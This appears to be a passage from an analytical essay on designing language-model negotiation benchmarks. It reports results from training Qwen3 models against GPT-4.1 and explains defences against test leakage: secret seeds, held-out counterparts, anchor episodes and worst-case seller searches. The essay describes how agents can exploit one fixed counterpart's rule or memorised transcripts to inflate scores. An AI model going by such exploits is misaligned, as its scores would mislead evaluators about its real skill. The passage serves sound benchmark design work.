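De Jonge intended MiCRO as a tool for examining tests, not as a practical negotiator, and language-model benchmarks could use simple strategies that way too. If a benchmark claims to measure how well agents read their opponents, its designers should first run the best strategy they can write that doesn't try to read opponents. TERMS-Bench's three bots are too weak for this check, and the 50-dollar bidding rule from the scoring section would be much better.

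### Training against a fixed opponent

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes the results of training language models in a negotiation simulator. In its round-robin, OpenAI's o3 was the most successful agent. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It took 77.0% of the surplus in completed deals when selling and 47.2% when buying, and it closed more than 95% of feasible deals in both roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, took 24.3% of the surplus and closed 86.4% of feasible deals.

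When no price suited both sides in the tournament, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time, while copies of o3 never did. An agent trained only against GPT-4.1 could therefore learn to rely on a weakness that stronger sellers don't have.

The study trained two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, the models imitated negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. In the second, they learned through reinforcement learning, bargaining with GPT-4.1 eight times in each scenario. The training encouraged behavior that earned more than the average of the eight attempts. The researchers then tested the models against GPT-4.1, their training opponent, and against o3-mini, which neither stage had included.

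The table shows two of the four combinations of model and role. Each cell gives the average share of the surplus per deal, the share of feasible negotiations that ended in a deal, and their product, which approximates surplus efficiency.

| Model and role | Stage | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B buyer | Before training | 22.4% × 53.5% = 0.12 | 11.2% × 57.0% = 0.06 |
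| 8B buyer | After imitation | 40.8% × 69.8% = 0.28 | 36.1% × 69.5% = 0.25 |
| 14B seller | Before training | 39.4% × 97.3% = 0.38 | 33.2% × 94.5% = 0.31 |
| 14B seller | After both stages | 40.2% × 99.0% = 0.40 | 37.8% × 95.5% = 0.36 |

Imitation greatly improved the smaller model as a buyer, and most of the improvement carried over to negotiations against o3-mini. It helped especially when the buyer had little to spend. In the fifth of negotiations with the lowest buyer limits, the model's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to scale its bids to the item's value instead of memorising prices.

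After imitation, the larger model conceded too little as a seller and closed only 49.3% of feasible deals with GPT-4.1, down from 97.3%. Its share per deal was no more than 68% according to the published breakdown, so its overall score was at most 0.34, below the 0.38 it had before training. Reporting only the share per deal would make the training look successful.

Reinforcement learning then pushed the models back towards closing deals, and their shares per deal returned to about their starting level. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which gave an agent zero for its payoff whether it sensibly walked away or accepted a loss. This helps explain why the smaller model, as a seller, made more loss-making deals when no price suited both sides. Its rate of such deals with o3-mini fell from 4.0% to 0.25% after imitation, then rose to 6.5% after reinforcement learning. With GPT-4.1,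 its training opponent, the rate rose only to 4.0%.

The reward doesn't explain everything, though. In feasible negotiations, its payoff component was surplus efficiency, and reinforcement learning raised this for the larger model as a seller. But the smaller model's share of the surplus as a buyer fell to 20.4% against GPT-4.1. Even if it had closed every deal, its surplus efficiency would have been no more than 0.20, compared with 0.28 after imitation alone. It therefore got worse at its training task against its training opponent. Payoff accounted for at most 1 of the 2.5 available reward points, and the rest rewarded valid commands and consistent offers, which may have weakened the incentive to bargain well.

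The larger model gained more against o3-mini than against GPT-4.1, so these results don't show that the models had overfitted to GPT-4.1. But they are weak evidence of general skill, because both test opponents came from OpenAI and the protocol and type of product didn't change. Transfer can also fail when the setting changes, as it did for the freight carrier that had trained without rivals. The researchers recommend training against a range of opponents, including earlier versions of the agent.

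### Making the counterpart harder to learn

The easiest defence is to hide some of the counterpart's characteristics and draw new ones for each negotiation, as TERMS-Bench does. One test of how much this helps is a buyer who bids the minimum price for the first four rounds, when the TERMS-Bench seller can't yet leave. Without noise, a neutral seller with an urgency of 0.5 that opens at 655 would lower its price to 589, 540, 503 and then 476.

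With the smallest noise setting, a buyer who knew the stance and urgency could estimate the limit from these prices with a standard error of about 19 dollars. Without that information, the buyer could only narrow the limit to between about 310 and 445 dollars, even allowing for only one standard error. Hiding the stance and urgency therefore protects the limit fairly well, but it doesn't stop an agent from learning that repeated bids usually succeed.

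Private seeds protect against the more damaging leak, which is exposure of the hidden limits. TERMS-Bench's seeds follow a simple recipe, so anyone with the generator and the recipe could recover every limit. Published transcripts can also reveal limits. One of TERMS-Bench's examples lists a seller's limit of 49.6 and a buyer's limit of 82.6. If that scenario stayed in the test, a model that had memorized the transcript could use its own limit to identify the scenario and recall the other side's limit.

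Benchmark designers can keep the generator public and add a secret number to each seed. This takes almost no work, but outsiders can no longer reproduce the exact scores. The secret also gives less protection with each use, because every negotiation with a commercial model passes through its provider's computers. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.4 rounds in one part of TERMS-Bench, and at that rate a full test would show its provider about 8,000 replies from the counterpart. Anyone who kept these records could train the next model on them, so testers should draw new seeds for that model.

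### Counterparts that agents haven't met

Neither defence deals with an agent that has learned the decision rule itself. Testers need to hold back whole counterparts to deal with such an agent. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a 2021 test suite for agents that share an environment, is an example of this approach. Developers train their agents in the environment, and the test then places them among background players they did not encounter in training.

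Holding back one of TERMS-Bench's six families wouldn't be enough, because all six use the same formulas with different numbers. An agent that had trained on five could still repeat a bid just above the limit against the sixth. Sellers with different rules would expose this habit. Here is what happens if the buyer repeats 410 for ten rounds against four sellers with a limit of 400:

| Seller's rule | Result |
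| --- | --- |
| TERMS-Bench, neutral, urgency 0.5 | A deal more than 99% of the time |
| Straight-line concession from 600 to 400 | A deal in round nine, because the next ask would be 400 |
| Relative tit-for-tat, opening at 600 | No deal; the ask never moves |
| MiCRO, opening at 700 | No deal; only the two highest asks appear |

With equal weight on each seller, the buyer would average about 47% of the zone, compared with 95% against the TERMS-Bench seller alone, because its strategy relied heavily on one rule.

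The designer has to check each additional rule for mistakes and compute a new reference policy for it. The choice of hidden rules also affects how agents rank. Holding back only imitators would favour agents that concede steadily, so a benchmark should report the score against each kind of seller separately.

### Renewing the test

Hidden counterparts become familiar too, so the benchmark's maintainers eventually have to replace them. To keep scores comparable, the new version can include some episodes from the old one as anchors. Suppose a group of new agents averages 0.68 on the anchor episodes and 0.63 on the new ones. The new episodes are then about 0.05 harder, and a score of 0.66 on them corresponds to about 0.71 on the old scale.

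The adjustment works only if the anchors haven't leaked. If familiarity had raised the agents' anchor scores by 0.04, the new episodes would be only 0.01 harder. The adjustment would then raise every new agent's score by 0.04 too much, and the benchmark scores would show progress that hadn't happened.

Simple bots are a useful check because they never learn. Maintainers can run the same bots on every version of a benchmark, and any change in the bots' scores must come from the test or from chance. But a change in difficulty can affect bots and language models differently, as TERMS-Bench's Adversarial family did. If the bots and the anchor episodes imply different adjustments, the maintainers should investigate before publishing a combined ranking.

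### Searching for the worst case

A tester can search for difficult counterparts with a program that varies the seller's settings within agreed bounds and keeps those that give the agent the lowest score. The search could reveal, for example, that an agent does well against most sellers but concedes everything to one that pauses its own concessions in round four.

The bounds matter because the worst possible seller never agrees to anything, so every agent scores zero against it. A better search maximizes the gap between the agent's earnings and the best possible earnings against the same seller. Since the tester knows the rules, they can approximate the best score for each candidate seller, though doing so every time adds computation.

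The search also needs many negotiations. Trying 100 sellers with 100 negotiations each would take 10,000 per agent, more than five times as many as the main TERMS-Bench test. Picking the lowest of 100 noisy averages exaggerates the agent's weakness. If all 100 sellers were equally difficult and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the lowest average would still fall about 0.06 below the true average. The tester should therefore run the chosen seller again on new negotiations and report only the second result.

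Different agents will have different worst sellers, so this no longer compares them against one fixed counterpart. The comparison is still fair if every agent gets the same search method and the same search budget. The result is most useful to a company that wants to know how badly its agent could do against a supplier who has studied it.

### Open rules and an unspoiled test

Keeping a test's rules secret makes it harder to exploit but also harder to check. Because TERMS-Bench's formulas are public, anyone can find quirks such as the seller's willingness to give up its whole profit. If the rules were secret, users would have to take the designers' word that the ranking was sound, and a mistake that favoured one style of bargaining could go unnoticed.

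A reasonable compromise is to publish the formulas, the generator and a practice set, but keep the test seeds and a few counterparts with different rules private. An independent reviewer could inspect the private files. Before testing begins, the organisers could also publish a cryptographic hash of those files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. When they retire that version of the test, they can release the files so that anyone can check them against the hash and look for errors.

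This delays scrutiny of the private counterparts, perhaps by a year, and users have to trust the reviewer in the meantime. The benchmark should also publish each agent's scores on the open and private parts side by side. If a new model gains 0.10 on the open counterparts and nothing on the private ones, it has probably learned those particular counterparts, and a company choosing a negotiator should give the gain little weight.
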